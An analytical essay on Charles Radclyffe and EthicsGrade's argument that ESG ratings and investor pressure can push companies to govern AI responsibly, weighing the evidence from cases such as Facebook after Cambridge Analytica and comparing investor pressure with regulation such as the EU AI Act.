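# Charles Radclyffe's case for investor pressure as a lever on responsible AI

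## Charles Radclyffe, EthicsGrade and how investors influence companies

Charles Radclyffe is a British technology entrepreneur who ran artificial intelligence at the fund manager Fidelity International and then co-founded EthicsGrade, an agency that graded companies on how well they governed their technology. In interviews, articles and a co-written paper, mostly from 2020 to 2023, Radclyffe argued that investors can push companies to use AI responsibly, because companies want investors' money and investors can charge more for it when a company manages its technology badly. To do this, investors need evidence that lets them compare companies' controls over data and algorithms.

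These companies are mostly ordinary users and sellers of digital technology, such as banks, airlines, phone makers, social networks and firms that sell recruitment software. Responsible use here means, for example, checking whether an algorithm discriminates, or having a plan for staff whose work a machine takes over.

### From data analytics to Fidelity

Radclyffe read law at Cambridge but went into business. His worry about digital ethics began at BIPB, a data analytics firm (now Keyrus). He launched its American operations in 2010 and later led the firm, according to London Tech Week's speaker profile, *Charles Radclyffe*. In an interview with TechRound, a British start-up news site, he described a gap at the firm between clients, who were excited about the commercial prospects, and engineers, who were excited about the puzzle. Some of the work came close to what he called "a creepy line".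 Several clients were large financial brands, and he feared that reputations would suffer if people understood how the firm gathered and used data. So he was concerned about harm to both the public and the business, and both concerns appear in his later argument.

Radclyffe then worked at banks. IPE's conference biography, *Charles Radclyffe*, lists head of technology at Deutsche Bank Labs in London among his past roles. The Org's *Charles Radclyffe* dates his job at Fidelity from October 2018 to February 2020. Fidelity cared about its reputation, and Radclyffe told TechRound that raising governance and ethics there was "like pushing an open door". The firm's investment teams then started asking how good the governance of technology was at the companies whose shares Fidelity was buying.

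Radclyffe could not answer because nobody was gathering the data in a usable form, according to A-Team Insight's *EthicsGrade Measures the ESG Risks of ESG Technology*. Radclyffe later told Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that investors were "craving" this data (Grady's *5 Q's with Charles Radclyffe, CEO of EthicsGrade*). The evidence for this at that stage is Radclyffe's memory of colleagues at one firm. But the questions suggested a model to copy. Investors already asked companies to report on carbon emissions and working conditions, and Radclyffe thought they could ask about the governance of technology too.

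### The investors' terms

Imagine a listed warehouse operator called Brackwell that hires 20,000 people a year. It uses AI software to score applications and reject the lowest-scoring half before a human reads any.

An investor thinking of buying Brackwell's shares will read its accounts and may also look at non-financial factors, grouped as environmental, social and governance (ESG). *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024), a paper that proposes a way for investors to assess responsible AI, defines ESG as a framework for evaluating a company's impact in those three areas. The electricity that Brackwell's software uses is an environmental matter. If the software rejects older applicants more often than equally good younger ones, that is a social matter, and if the board has never asked whether it does, that is a governance matter. Radclyffe sorted the effects of AI in much this way in *Data and Digital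 Ethics in ESG* (2021), an episode of the Georgian Impact Podcast that is the fullest single account of EthicsGrade's early work.

The investor cannot see inside Brackwell and so depends on disclosure, meaning what the company reports publicly about its practices, by choice or because the law requires it. A sentence in the annual report about valuing fairness counts as disclosure, and so does a table of rejection rates by age and sex, but only the table would help anyone judge the software. Fowler (2026) reports in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* that the share of large American companies in the S&P 500 index making disclosures about AI rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Fowler also found a wide gap between companies' stated principles and their execution.

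A fund with shares in two thousand companies will not read all their annual reports for remarks on recruitment software, but it can buy ESG ratings, which score how well a company manages ESG factors. The rating agency's analysts read what Brackwell has published, may send it a questionnaire, and turn what they learn into a number or a letter.

Whether a bad score worries the fund depends on financial materiality, which is how much an issue could affect the company's value. Harmful issues are often financially material, but not always. Faulty software that filters 20,000 hires a year could bring lawsuits and leave warehouses short of staff. If Brackwell used the same software only to pick a dozen interns, it would be just as unfair to the people it turned away but would barely affect the share price.

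A fund that already owns the shares can practise stewardship, which means using ownership to influence the company. Its managers might meet Brackwell's chair in private and ask for an independent test of the software. If the chair dismisses the request, they can make it public or vote against directors at the annual meeting.

Investors can also affect Brackwell's cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract lenders and shareholders. Say Brackwell wants to borrow £200 million. If lenders who distrust its management ask for 5.5% a year where they would otherwise have taken 5%, the loan costs an extra £1 million a year. Shares work similarly. A crude way to value a company that pays its shareholders the same sum every year for ever is to divide that sum by the return they require:

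value = yearly payout ÷ required return

With a payout of £80 million a year, Brackwell is worth £1 billion to shareholders who require an 8% return and about £889 million to those who require 9%. This assumes that no other investors step in on the old terms. Radclyffe said on the podcast that companies which ignore raters' surveys increasingly face a higher cost of capital, but he did not say how much higher.

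### Good works and governance

Long before ESG, companies published accounts of their good works under the name of corporate social responsibility. On the Georgian Impact Podcast, Radclyffe distinguishes the two by who starts the work and how closely it relates to the business. Corporate social responsibility consists of one-off activities, such as a charity run or a local community project, that enthusiastic staff start and that have little to do with how the company makes its money. ESG, as he uses the term, begins with the board, which decides what effect the company should have and builds that into its operations. Managers then measure the results, because they need them to manage the work, and the company reports them to outsiders.

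If Brackwell paid for a coding club at a nearby school and left its hiring software unchanged, that would be corporate social responsibility. On Radclyffe's account, an ESG approach would mean making a director accountable for the software, testing it regularly for bias, setting a rule for what happens when it fails, and publishing the results.

Much of what companies publish about AI ethics fails this standard. Radclyffe gave the example of the AI principles that Samsung and HSBC had published around the time of the podcast, which he described as marketing. He said senior people gather in a room with sticky notes and agree on the "six or seven least offensive words". Such statements have some value, but an investor can learn almost nothing from them about whether the company is carrying a risk. Radclyffe wanted to see protocols. He also said the ESG world was full of "watermelons", companies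 that look green on the outside but are red inside. The standard therefore describes what ESG is supposed to be, and much ESG reporting doesn't meet it.

### How EthicsGrade graded companies

Radclyffe says EthicsGrade started in February 2020, but TechRound's company profile, *15. EthicsGrade*, gives 2019 and names Will Llewelyn as the other founder. EthicsGrade's subject was corporate digital responsibility, meaning how a company manages the social, ethical and environmental effects of its technology.

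By mid-2021 EthicsGrade was asking 171 questions about each of 232 companies. Radclyffe admitted on the podcast that the work was very manual, with "lots of Excel", and took an analyst about a day per company. In an eight-hour day that leaves less than three minutes per question, so an analyst could check whether a company had published a policy but would have far too little time to find out whether anyone followed it. EthicsGrade planned to train a model on the accumulated answers until one analyst could rate seven companies a day. Radclyffe thought quality would be in doubt at any faster pace.

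Asset managers paid for a feed of the data, which they used to help decide what to buy and sell. Consumers, journalists and academics could download two-page scorecards for free. Radclyffe was selling the kind of data he argues investors need, which is a good reason to want independent evidence for his claims about investor demand.

The results were mostly poor. In 2022, TechRound reported that 89 of 302 companies scored C or above. Only a handful, including Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom, got an A. Another 90 received an "R", which meant that EthicsGrade's analysts were not confident enough in a company's governance to grade it, sometimes because the company was young or had only begun to use AI.

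The changes in grades that quarter are more revealing than the grades themselves. Three companies rose, including Instagram, which went from D to C, and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, which went from D to B after it published white papers on security and privacy. Researchers had earlier caught Xiaomi collecting users' data without explicit consent. Eighteen companies fell. Alibaba Cloud dropped from D to R because it had removed information about retraining staff whose jobs it had automated, and British Airways dropped from R to "NR" because a link to its material on workers' rights had expired.

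EthicsGrade graded the evidence of governance that outsiders could see, and Radclyffe said openly that the companies that rated well were the ones best able to surface it. The summaries in a company press release, Finextra's *EthicsGrade utilises ChatGPT to firm up ESG ratings* (2023), also assess visible evidence. Apple scored 65.49, a C, and was criticised partly because EthicsGrade had found no AI ethics board with a clear membership and no body with the power to veto a project on ethical grounds. HSBC scored 56.52, a D, and TikTok scored 32.03, an NR. A low score could mean weak governance or just a thin website, and a rise from D to B shows that a company has published more, but not necessarily that its software treats anyone better.

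The scores by industry are more awkward for the thesis. Tech Monitor reported that cloud computing providers did best, averaging 65.5 out of 100, while sellers of human resources software averaged 50.1. Brackwell would buy its hiring tool from this sort of seller, and Radclyffe warned that one mistake in such a platform would spread to all its customers. Tech Monitor attributed the cloud providers' lead to pressure from buyers, who want their data kept safe. Financial technology start-ups did badly, with Revolut scoring 39, and Radclyffe blamed their investors. He said they wanted higher valuations, whereas shareholders in traditional banks wanted management to keep risks down. So by Radclyffe's own account, investor pressure can work against good governance as well as for it, depending on what the investors want.

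### From asking the questions to answering them

To supplement public documents, EthicsGrade invited companies to add private information through a survey platform called InsideView. Radclyffe told A-Team Insight that sending each company only the 20 or so questions that mattered most for it brought "a very good response rate". The company's later TechRound profile, however, describes a struggle to obtain non-public data. According to TechRound's *41. EthicsAnswer*, when the team asked chief sustainability officers how to build a better survey, they all replied that they were overwhelmed by surveys and wanted help answering them.

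EthicsGrade already had software that filled in parts of its own questionnaire in advance. Around 2023 it began to turn this into a product for companies that receive ESG questionnaires, first called MagicAnswer and then EthicsAnswer. A user uploads a survey, and the software drafts answers from the company's published reports or private files and attaches the evidence. Tess Buckley, an AI ethicist at EthicsGrade, said in A-Team Insight's *EthicsAnswer Creates ESG-Trained AI to Ease Disclosure Pain* that a single request might take two days, by which time another had arrived, and that staff spent time reporting on sustainability that they could have spent improving it.

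Buckley had a product to sell, but EthicsGrade had learned the lesson from its own difficulties. Questionnaires are one of the main ways investors' interest reaches a company, but the people who received these were too busy filling them in to do much about the issues they covered. In its accounts, EthicsGrade blames its change of direction on this shortage of answers. The accounts don't include the number of asset managers who had been paying for the ratings, so it is hard to tell whether a shortage of buyers also played a part.

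The business is small and now trades from Cardiff as EA Global AI. *Ea Global Ai Limited*, from the company-data service Endole, records a change of name in December 2024, and seven employees and net liabilities of about £828,500 in May 2025. The company's software has expanded well beyond ESG to tenders and the questionnaires that buyers send to suppliers. Its origin story has also changed. Floww's promotional profile, *EA seeks to drive enterprise efficiency with its form-filling AI platform* (2024), traces the business to the inefficient ESG data and administrative burden on companies that Radclyffe noticed at Fidelity, but omits the investment teams' questions about technology.

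Radclyffe still runs the company. Announcing a new head of strategic accounts in July 2026, he spoke of the "increasing pressure" on customers to complete forms faster and more accurately (Business News Wales, *EA Global AI Appoints Remco Schut as Head of Strategic Accounts*, 2026). His public statements since 2024 have been about the product, and his argument that investors can make companies govern AI responsibly comes from the earlier texts.

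## How Radclyffe thinks investor pressure changes companies

Radclyffe never set out the whole argument in one place, but its parts appear in several interviews and articles and fit together. In his view, AI creates liabilities that a company's balance sheet leaves out, so investors need to know how well the company manages them, which they can only learn if it discloses its working procedures. Rating agencies then compare the company with its peers. Companies that score badly or disclose nothing pay more for capital and lose reputation, so their boards improve governance.

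### From hidden liabilities to the boardroom

In *AI Is an ESG Issue*, an interview with BRINK News, Radclyffe describes ESG as "all about non-balance sheet risks and liabilities". He says an AI system may be an asset but can equally be a liability. Brackwell, the imaginary warehouse operator, might list its hiring software among its assets, but its balance sheet would probably not show the risk that rejected applicants sue. In his interview with Grady, Radclyffe adds that every company creates risk because every company digitalises, and that investors need to know "the relative maturity of the mitigation".

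Radclyffe thinks they can't learn this from lists of principles, and he gave BRINK News an example of how they might. Suppose a company considers using facial recognition to let staff into the office without a swipe card. It asks the people affected, decides against the system and explains why. Later it considers the same technology for guarding a factory, and decides that security there matters more than privacy. Five or ten such decisions, with reasons, would give engineers a kind of case law for new situations. If the company published them, an investor could also see how it behaves when interests conflict.

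In *Comparing your Digital Ethics ratings to your competitors*, an article for the British technology trade body techUK, Radclyffe argues that ratings push companies to improve by measuring them against their peers and their own past. A rating should estimate how likely a company's governance is to prevent "expensive mistakes", which he says do lasting harm to reputation, raise the cost of capital and add to the "techlash", the public backlash against the industry.

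In this article, making a mistake raises a company's cost of capital, whereas on the Georgian Impact Podcast, failing to answer raters' surveys does. The difference matters because if investors charge Brackwell more for capital when it doesn't answer, its directors have a reason to test the software now, but if investors do so only after a scandal, the directors may gamble that there won't be one.

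The evidence Radclyffe's circle offers is mostly about what happens to companies after something goes wrong. A-Team Insight cites research by the rating agency Sustainalytics, which found that companies' stock returns were down 8.7% one year after a cyberattack. But a biased hiring tool is easier to miss than a cyberattack and can run for years before anyone notices. Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, which reports 2025 data on almost 3,000 companies, describes weak board oversight of AI as a potentially "unpriced risk", meaning that investors may not yet factor it into prices.

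Radclyffe says least about how boards respond. He advises them to ask employees, customers, investors and other groups what they care about, and to treat concerns that several groups share as the biggest risks. He told the podcast about a chief executive whose investors wanted the company to be "more ESG". The executive had received a list of the United Nations' sustainable development goals to map his business against, and could not see their relevance. His investors were pressing him without having worked out what they wanted the company to change.

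Boards can also respond to investor pressure with changes that are only for show. According to MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance*, the share of large and medium-sized companies in developed markets with an AI expert on the board rose from 15% in December 2021 to 25% in June 2025, but only 14% of boards had put that expertise to effective use.

### Whether good governance pays

Unlike many people, Radclyffe does not sell ESG as a way to beat the market. "I'm not in that group of people", he told the podcast, admitting that this might sound strange from someone who ran an ESG company. He compared a business to a three-legged stool that stands on shareholder returns, risk management and its impact on the world. He thinks good companies balance the three, and that improving their impact does not have to be justified by higher shareholder returns.

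This fits his claim about the cost of capital better than the usual sales pitch does. When Brackwell's lenders charge 5.5% instead of 5%, they earn the extra half a percentage point. If no lawsuit comes, they earn more than the lenders who stayed away on principle. So investors who penalise bad governance may have to give up some return, and they need another reason to do it, either because they think the risk is real or because they care about the harm.

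Radclyffe did not always keep to this position. In *ESG and the risks of digitalisation*, an article for The Payments Association from about early 2023, he says investors came to realise that firms which dealt with their environmental harms "outperformed their peers". He cites no study for this.

### Casinos, banks and fraud

The same article explains financial materiality with two casinos, one on the Miami shoreline and one in central Paris. If the sea around Florida rose by half a metre, the Miami casino might lose some visitors, and a rise of two metres could put it out of business. Neither rise would make much difference to the Paris casino.

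For technology, Radclyffe points to TSB, a British bank whose computer systems failed in 2018. He puts its losses from the outage at nearly £300 million, on top of a £48 million fine. Similarly, Royal Mail could not send parcels abroad after a cyberattack over the New Year of 2022/23. These cases support the claim that badly governed technology can cost shareholders a lot of money. But they are easy cases, because the failures hurt both the companies and their customers. Brackwell's software, by contrast, could treat applicants unfairly for years while saving the company money.

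Radclyffe's other examples are Wirecard, a German payments company, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, both of which collapsed amid fraud. He concedes that both were badly run and had not necessarily implemented technology badly, but he complains that many ESG analysts overlooked the risks because these were tech companies. Some analysts did better with Equifax, which holds consumers' credit records. Wealth Professional's *Why Facebook's fall didn't stun ESG-watching funds* reports that Equifax lost its place in a family of MSCI indexes over poor data security a year before its huge breach in 2017.

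### What Cambridge Analytica cost Facebook

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Radclyffe, citing Bloomberg, writes that the impact on Facebook was 15% in the short term and 58% "over a long-term view", which he calls highly material for investors. He does not give the dates or say what fell by 58%, but he probably means the share price.

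The 15% is about right. The shares closed at $185.09 on 16 March, just before the news, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018). Associated Press' *Facebook shares bounce back to pre-scandal level* (2018) puts the fall that month at 13%, and InvestmentNews' *Facebook data privacy issue already identified by ESG investment screens* puts it at nearly 18%. As that last title suggests, some ESG analysts had already flagged the problem, but the price fell when the newspapers reported it.

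By 10 May the shares had returned to their starting price. Some ethical funds had dropped them (Board Agenda, 2018), but evidently enough other investors were willing to buy.

The 58% doesn't match any fall in the share price in 2018 or 2019. A fall of that size from the pre-scandal price of $185.09 would have left the shares at about $78. Their low was $123.05, on 24 December 2018, according to Schaeffer's Investment Research's *Facebook Stock Hits New Low After Wedbush Note* (2018). That is 34% below the pre-scandal price, or 44% below the record of $218 that Fortune (2019) gives for July 2018. By 24 July 2019 the shares had recovered to $204.66 (Fox Business' *Facebook investors shrug off $5B fine, as critics blast FTC*). They might have risen further without the scandal, but Radclyffe doesn't estimate how much.

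Even the 34% probably overstates the effect of the scandal. The shares fell 19% on 26 July 2018, after Facebook warned that its profit margins would shrink for several years (The Business Standard's *Facebook's stock hits record high, signaling recovery after extended historic slump*). User growth was slowing too. Midpage's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc*, a summary of a shareholder lawsuit, reports that Facebook attributed its weak results to European data protection law and its own work on privacy. So investors may have sold the shares partly because protecting users would cost money, which is the opposite of the pressure Radclyffe's argument depends on.

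The shareholders in that case argue that the privacy revelations caused their losses. According to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), an appeals court found this plausible enough in 2023 for the case to continue, but that finding is far from proof.

In July 2019 news broke that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, would fine Facebook about $5 billion over privacy. Facebook's shares rose 1.81%, which added $10.4 billion to its value (TechSpot's *Facebook's $5 billion fine adds $10 billion to company's value*). MIT Technology Review explained that the settlement did not change how Facebook collected and shared data, so it did not threaten the company's profits. Investors may also have been relieved, since the regulator had considered penalties worth tens of billions. When Facebook confirmed the fine later that month, its shares rose more than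 3% after hours, though Kahn and Dunn (2019), in *Facebook Shrugs Off a $5 Billion Fine*, note that it had also just reported 28% growth in revenue.

Other shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and fellow directors for failing to stop the privacy violations, originally seeking at least $7 billion. A court approved a $190 million settlement in April 2026, and insurers will pay it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The case gives directors some reason to worry about privacy, but not a very pressing one.

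### Harm to people and danger to shareholders

Facebook's recovery illustrates the common objection to relying on investors that a harm to the public may not stay a problem for shareholders. Rydzak writes in *ESG Data Needs a Human Rights Upgrade* that ESG ratings are "still designed to protect profits, not people". His example is Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. A research group accused it of selling the Chinese government products that could detect the facial features of Uyghurs, a persecuted minority, but Sustainalytics still classified it as "Low Risk". Rydzak adds that large tech companies often get good ESG scores simply because they pollute less than heavy industry.

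A rating agency could answer that it never promised to measure harm. *Alternative ESG Ratings* (Hughes, Urban and Wójcik, 2021) distinguishes investors who put their values first from those who consider ESG factors to protect or increase financial value. Mainstream ESG investors are mostly in the second group, and mainstream ESG ratings suit their purpose.

Radclyffe agrees that a one-sided view of materiality is "problematic", because it leaves out the harm a company causes. He imagines a chemical company that pollutes a river. Dead fish don't appear among its costs, but they may become highly material if people sue or regulators step in.

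Radclyffe's argument goes only part of the way to double materiality, the view that a company's effects on the world count as well as the world's effects on the company. In his example, the fish count because they might eventually cost the company money. If the river ran through a country with weak courts and no regulator, they would no longer count on his reasoning, though they still would under double materiality.

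Radclyffe has a better reply on the podcast, where he says ESG is about a company's impact outside its financial results and about how investors "align their capital to values". Investors who do this would care about the fish whether or not anyone sued. But the pressure then depends on how much money they control, and in 2018 they did not control enough to keep Facebook's share price down.

### Marking one's own homework

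Investors need some way to tell good governance from bad, whichever harms they care about. Radclyffe discusses this in most detail in a paper about ALTAI, the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a group of 52 experts, who named seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. In July 2020 the group published ALTAI as an online checklist for organisations to assess their own systems against these requirements.

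The questions are practical, such as whether someone can safely stop the system, whether anyone has attacked it to find its weaknesses, and whether the company can trace which data led to a decision. The user chooses or types answers, and the tool produces a diagram of scores and a list of recommended improvements.

In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023) praise ALTAI for moving from principles to procedures and for showing that a governance review can produce a number. But they object that companies assess themselves. Brackwell's managers could run one quick bias test and tick the box without anyone checking their work. Radclyffe and colleagues want independent auditors and rating schemes, like those that financial reporting already has.

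They also want the assessment to account for risk. ALTAI applies the same standard to software that allocates seats on a plane and software that helps fly it. A company with modest controls might deserve a good score for the seating software and a terrible one for the flight software.

Finally, they argue that a company needs to know how it compares with its peers. A start-up or a firm trying out AI for the first time may score low for good reasons, and will prefer to keep the result private. A comparison with similar organisations is fairer, and it shows managers how urgently they need to act. They take credit ratings, academic grades and car safety ratings as their models.

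This is probably right. If Brackwell scores 60, an investor learns much more from hearing that its competitors score 80. But the best company in a bad industry may still be bad. EthicsGrade itself gave sellers of human resources software low scores as a group, so an investor would want a minimum standard as well as a ranking.

The paper argues by analogy and does not test whether companies improve once someone publishes the comparison. It also recommends the kind of service that Radclyffe's company sold.

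The paper argues that a company with a low score can limit the damage from a failure by saying "we knew it was weak, and we are working to fix it". This argument seems to me to fail outright, because a shareholder or a judge could take that statement as an admission that the company had knowingly run a faulty system.

### When raters disagree

Peer comparison also requires raters to broadly agree about which companies are better. On the Georgian Impact Podcast, Radclyffe said that ESG ratings from different agencies had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings (1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none). His figures match an early version of a study that compared five agencies (MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*).

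The published version of *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) is worse for the raters. It compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies and found an average correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.30 for governance, where Radclyffe places much of his own subject. According to Rydzak, Sustainalytics rated Dahua "Low Risk" while MSCI gave it the lowest possible score.

Mixed signals weaken the pressure on companies. Berg and colleagues point out that a company that gets them doesn't know which improvements the market will reward, so it may invest too little in any of them.

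Radclyffe blamed the disagreement on values. He said raters bring their own views and deny it, which he called "the big fraud, for want of a better word". He compared a rating to a ready-made cake that fund managers try to take apart so that they can bake their own. His solution was to personalise ratings so that they reflected each investor's own values. He joked to Grady that EthicsGrade would have succeeded when the *New York Times* and the *New York Post* both used its engine to produce an index for their readers.

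But values explain only part of the disagreement. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and split the divergence by cause:

| Cause | Example | Share of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | One agency counts labour practices more heavily than another does | 6% |

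Personalised ratings let investors choose the weights and perhaps the scope, but they don't settle how to measure whether Brackwell's software discriminates, which is mostly a question of fact. If investors all used EthicsGrade's data, they would at least have the same measurements, along with the mistakes in them.

### Whether personalised ratings weaken the signal

Suppose Brackwell scores 30 out of 100 for fairness in hiring and 90 for energy use. One fund gives fairness 80% of the weight and energy 20%, and another does the reverse:

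first fund: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42

second fund: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78

The first fund may sell while the second buys, and Brackwell's cost of capital may hardly change. In that sense, personalised ratings weaken the signal. But if Brackwell raises its fairness score to 60, both funds' ratings of it rise, to 66 and 84. Investors who disagree about how much fairness matters can still push the company in the same direction.

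Investor pressure stops working when investors disagree about what counts as an improvement. Radclyffe's example is facial recognition, which he expected people in China to accept much more readily than people in Germany. If one investor rates a company higher for using it and another rates it lower, the company can please one of them whether or not it uses the technology.

Radclyffe seems to have wanted EthicsGrade to give everyone the same signal and also to give each user a personal one. On the podcast he compared its ratings to the energy label on a fridge, which works because every shopper sees the same label. Later in the interview he compared its service to YouTube, where everyone watches something different. He also told TechRound that EthicsGrade would publish companies' ratings alongside their stated values, so that users could judge them by their own criteria. Publishing the two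 together would expose hypocrisy, but a company could look better by promising less.

Other researchers share his dislike of a single official rating. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising ratings would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate. In a later piece that shares the title *Aggregate Confusion* with the 2022 study, Berg (2025) favours standardising what companies disclose and leaving the interpretation open. Brackwell would then have to publish its rejection rates by age and sex in the same form as its competitors, and each investor could decide how much those rates mattered.

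## Investor pressure compared with regulation

Radclyffe presents investor pressure as a complement to law, not a substitute for it. In his account, regulators set a minimum standard, and investors and customers reward the companies that exceed it. Investors can also act before a law is in place, which he once feared would take many years.

### The argument from delay

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018, 24 years after the web cookie, a small file that lets a website recognise a returning visitor, was introduced in 1994. In their 2023 paper on ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment checklist for AI, Radclyffe and colleagues write that if AI regulation moved at the same speed, enforcement would begin "sometime in the mid 2030s". They blame the delay on regulators who wait for problems instead of anticipating them.

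The date depends on when the AI boom began. The paper dates it from Geoffrey Hinton's discovery that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks, gave better results on large data sets than other methods did on smaller ones. But the work it cites for this is from 2006, which gives too early a date:

2006 + 24 = 2030

The count has to start between about 2010 and 2012 to reach the mid-2030s. The later year, which gives 2036, is a reasonable choice because Hinton and two students used a deep neural network to win an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012.

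The web side of the comparison is also weak. The EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995 and its first rules on cookies in 2002, so Europeans had some protection, though weaker, for most of the 24 years it took to get a strong law with large fines.

The forecast depended on a condition that did not hold. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the first bans applied in February 2025, and most of the remaining rules applied in August 2026. Counting from 2012, the first bans took 13 years and most of the remaining rules took 14. Even counting from 2006, they took 19 and 20 years. Radclyffe told TechRound that his "greatest fear" had been a repeat of GDPR, but that AI rules were arriving in a "much more compressed time".

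Fourteen years is still a long time. Brackwell, hiring 20,000 people a year, could fill 280,000 jobs in that period.

### Bans, duties and labels

The 2021 draft of the AI Act banned a short list of practices, including subliminal manipulation and social scoring by public authorities, with fines of up to 6% of a company's global turnover. Discussing the draft on the Georgian Impact Podcast, Radclyffe said that people like him had been calling for red lines and "didn't really expect to get our wish".

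Companies with high-risk systems would have to assess them against the law's requirements and report on them. Radclyffe thought human resources software was the most interesting example because almost every organisation uses it. Brackwell's hiring tool would count as high-risk. Radclyffe told BRINK News that the draft required companies to manage risk and quality, and to build those controls into their dealings with suppliers. Under those rules, Brackwell could not simply trust the firm that sold it the software.

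The draft offered a voluntary scheme for most other AI, apart from some labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes. Radclyffe expected companies to insist that their own "particular, special shape of AI system" fell outside the strict rules, and he saw a role for EthicsGrade there. His models were the energy label on a fridge and the European car safety programme Euro NCAP, whose ratings separate very safe cars from those that "just inch over the regulatory requirements". Someone choosing a phone could likewise take the maker's AI ethics into account. When Grady asked about upcoming regulation in 2023, Radclyffe again said there had to be a way to encourage companies to go further, especially on transparency.

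Neither model works quite like EthicsGrade. EU law requires manufacturers to put the energy label on fridges and prescribes how they measure electricity use, and other EU rules keep the least efficient fridges off the market. Euro NCAP is closer to what Radclyffe had in mind, because it awards its stars separately from the legal approval that every car needs. But EthicsGrade's analysts mostly read documents, whereas Euro NCAP's testers crash real cars, which makes its ratings far more useful to drivers than ratings based on manufacturers' published safety policies would be.

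Radclyffe hoped the law would help solve this problem. He told TechRound that the Act would work like ESG regulation, because companies would have to disclose their internal governance and some facts about how their technology performed. Common performance measures would emerge, and outsiders could use them to compare companies. If he was right, regulation would give investors the evidence they need to apply pressure.

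New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, which Radclyffe mentioned to BRINK News, are an example of the kind of evidence a law can produce. They require employers to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary that compares results by sex and ethnicity.

### Public bodies and regulators

The 2023 paper is also Radclyffe's most direct appeal to governments. He and his co-authors want public bodies to use ALTAI for their own AI projects, and want early AI regulators, which they call "proto-regulators", to insist on it. They cite two British failures in 2020: the algorithm that allocated exam results, and the outdated system that cut off records of COVID tests.

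The paper takes the British government's move to the web as its precedent. After a few quick successes, such as putting the car safety certificate check online, the government made every web project go through a central digital team. The paper proposes the same approach for AI, run by a statutory body. This recommendation fills a gap in the case for investor pressure, which doesn't work on public bodies such as an exam regulator because they have no shareholders.

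Regulators would also need "teeth" to get organisations to adopt ALTAI. The paper does not specify what these should be, but it clearly implies that ratings alone would not be enough to move companies. It advises industry to "get with the programme" and prepare for legislation, which would "surely" come.

In return, the paper argues, ratings would help regulators focus on the most urgent problems and avoid overreaching. A regulator with a small staff would benefit from a list of where to look first, but one that followed EthicsGrade's grades might spend its time on firms that publish little on their websites and miss a harmful system that was well documented. Ratings would be a better guide if they also drew on tests or complaints.

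### The case for relying on law

The law can protect applicants whom Brackwell's software unfairly rejects, even if those rejections cost shareholders nothing. It also binds companies whose owners want growth above all, as Radclyffe thought the backers of financial technology start-ups did. A legislature can also forbid a practice that investors can only make more expensive. The AI Act, for example, generally bans emotion recognition in workplaces, even if it is profitable.

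In *Regulating Facebook*, a student research paper at the University of Ottawa, Christina Lawand concludes that the company's efforts to regulate itself after Cambridge Analytica were "inconsistent, insufficient, and motivated by profit over ethics", and that governments should set rules for AI before companies deploy it. Such rules might not pass, however. Lawand also studied the 2018 hearings at which members of Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg, and found that party divisions and a shallow understanding of the technology got in the way of effective proposals.

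Rafael Savva, a law lecturer at Lancaster University, calls for further regulation of investors themselves. EU law already requires large investors to publish a policy on how they engage with companies, including how they monitor the companies' effects on society and the environment, or to explain why they have not. But the law leaves most of the key terms undefined, so an investor can comply without saying much. In *Encouraging Institutional Shareholders to Undertake Double-Materiality-Minded Engagement Practices Through Regulation*, Savva argues that the market alone will not lead investors to consider companies' effects on the world in their stewardship, and proposes rules on who sits in investors' stewardship teams and what those teams must do. If Savva is right, even the investor pressure that Radclyffe wants depends partly on law.

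Investors lack some powers that a government could have. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that government be able to block risky training of the most advanced models. That power would go far beyond the disclosure and ratings that Radclyffe discussed for ordinary companies.

Regulators need staff to use their legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

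### Acting before the law arrives

Investors who press companies on AI tend to present this pressure as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management, an American firm that specialises in sustainable investment, said in 2024 that good legislation would be ideal but that "we can't just wait around for regulation". He thought investors should ask first about governance, because good governance covers many problems at once. Brandon Rees of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, wanted investors to agree ethical guidelines with companies instead of waiting for government. Both appear in Sustainable Investor's *Keeping up with AI*, published soon after California's governor vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

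The veto illustrates their point. A fund can write to Brackwell tomorrow without a legislative majority or a governor's signature, though Brackwell can ignore the letter. A fund can also write to companies in countries with no AI law.

Investors may also be useful to lawmakers. In a 2026 article for the PRI, a network that promotes responsible investment, Toby Sparwasser Soroka and Thomas Abrams wrote about a United Nations conference on AI governance. They found little concrete AI regulation, and found that governments wanted better evidence of risk, which tends to become available only after harm has occurred. They suggest that investors supply this evidence, because investors see AI risk "where it becomes financially material" across many companies and countries.

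Investors are worth asking about lawsuits and failed systems, but their data will tend to leave out harms that cost shareholders little.

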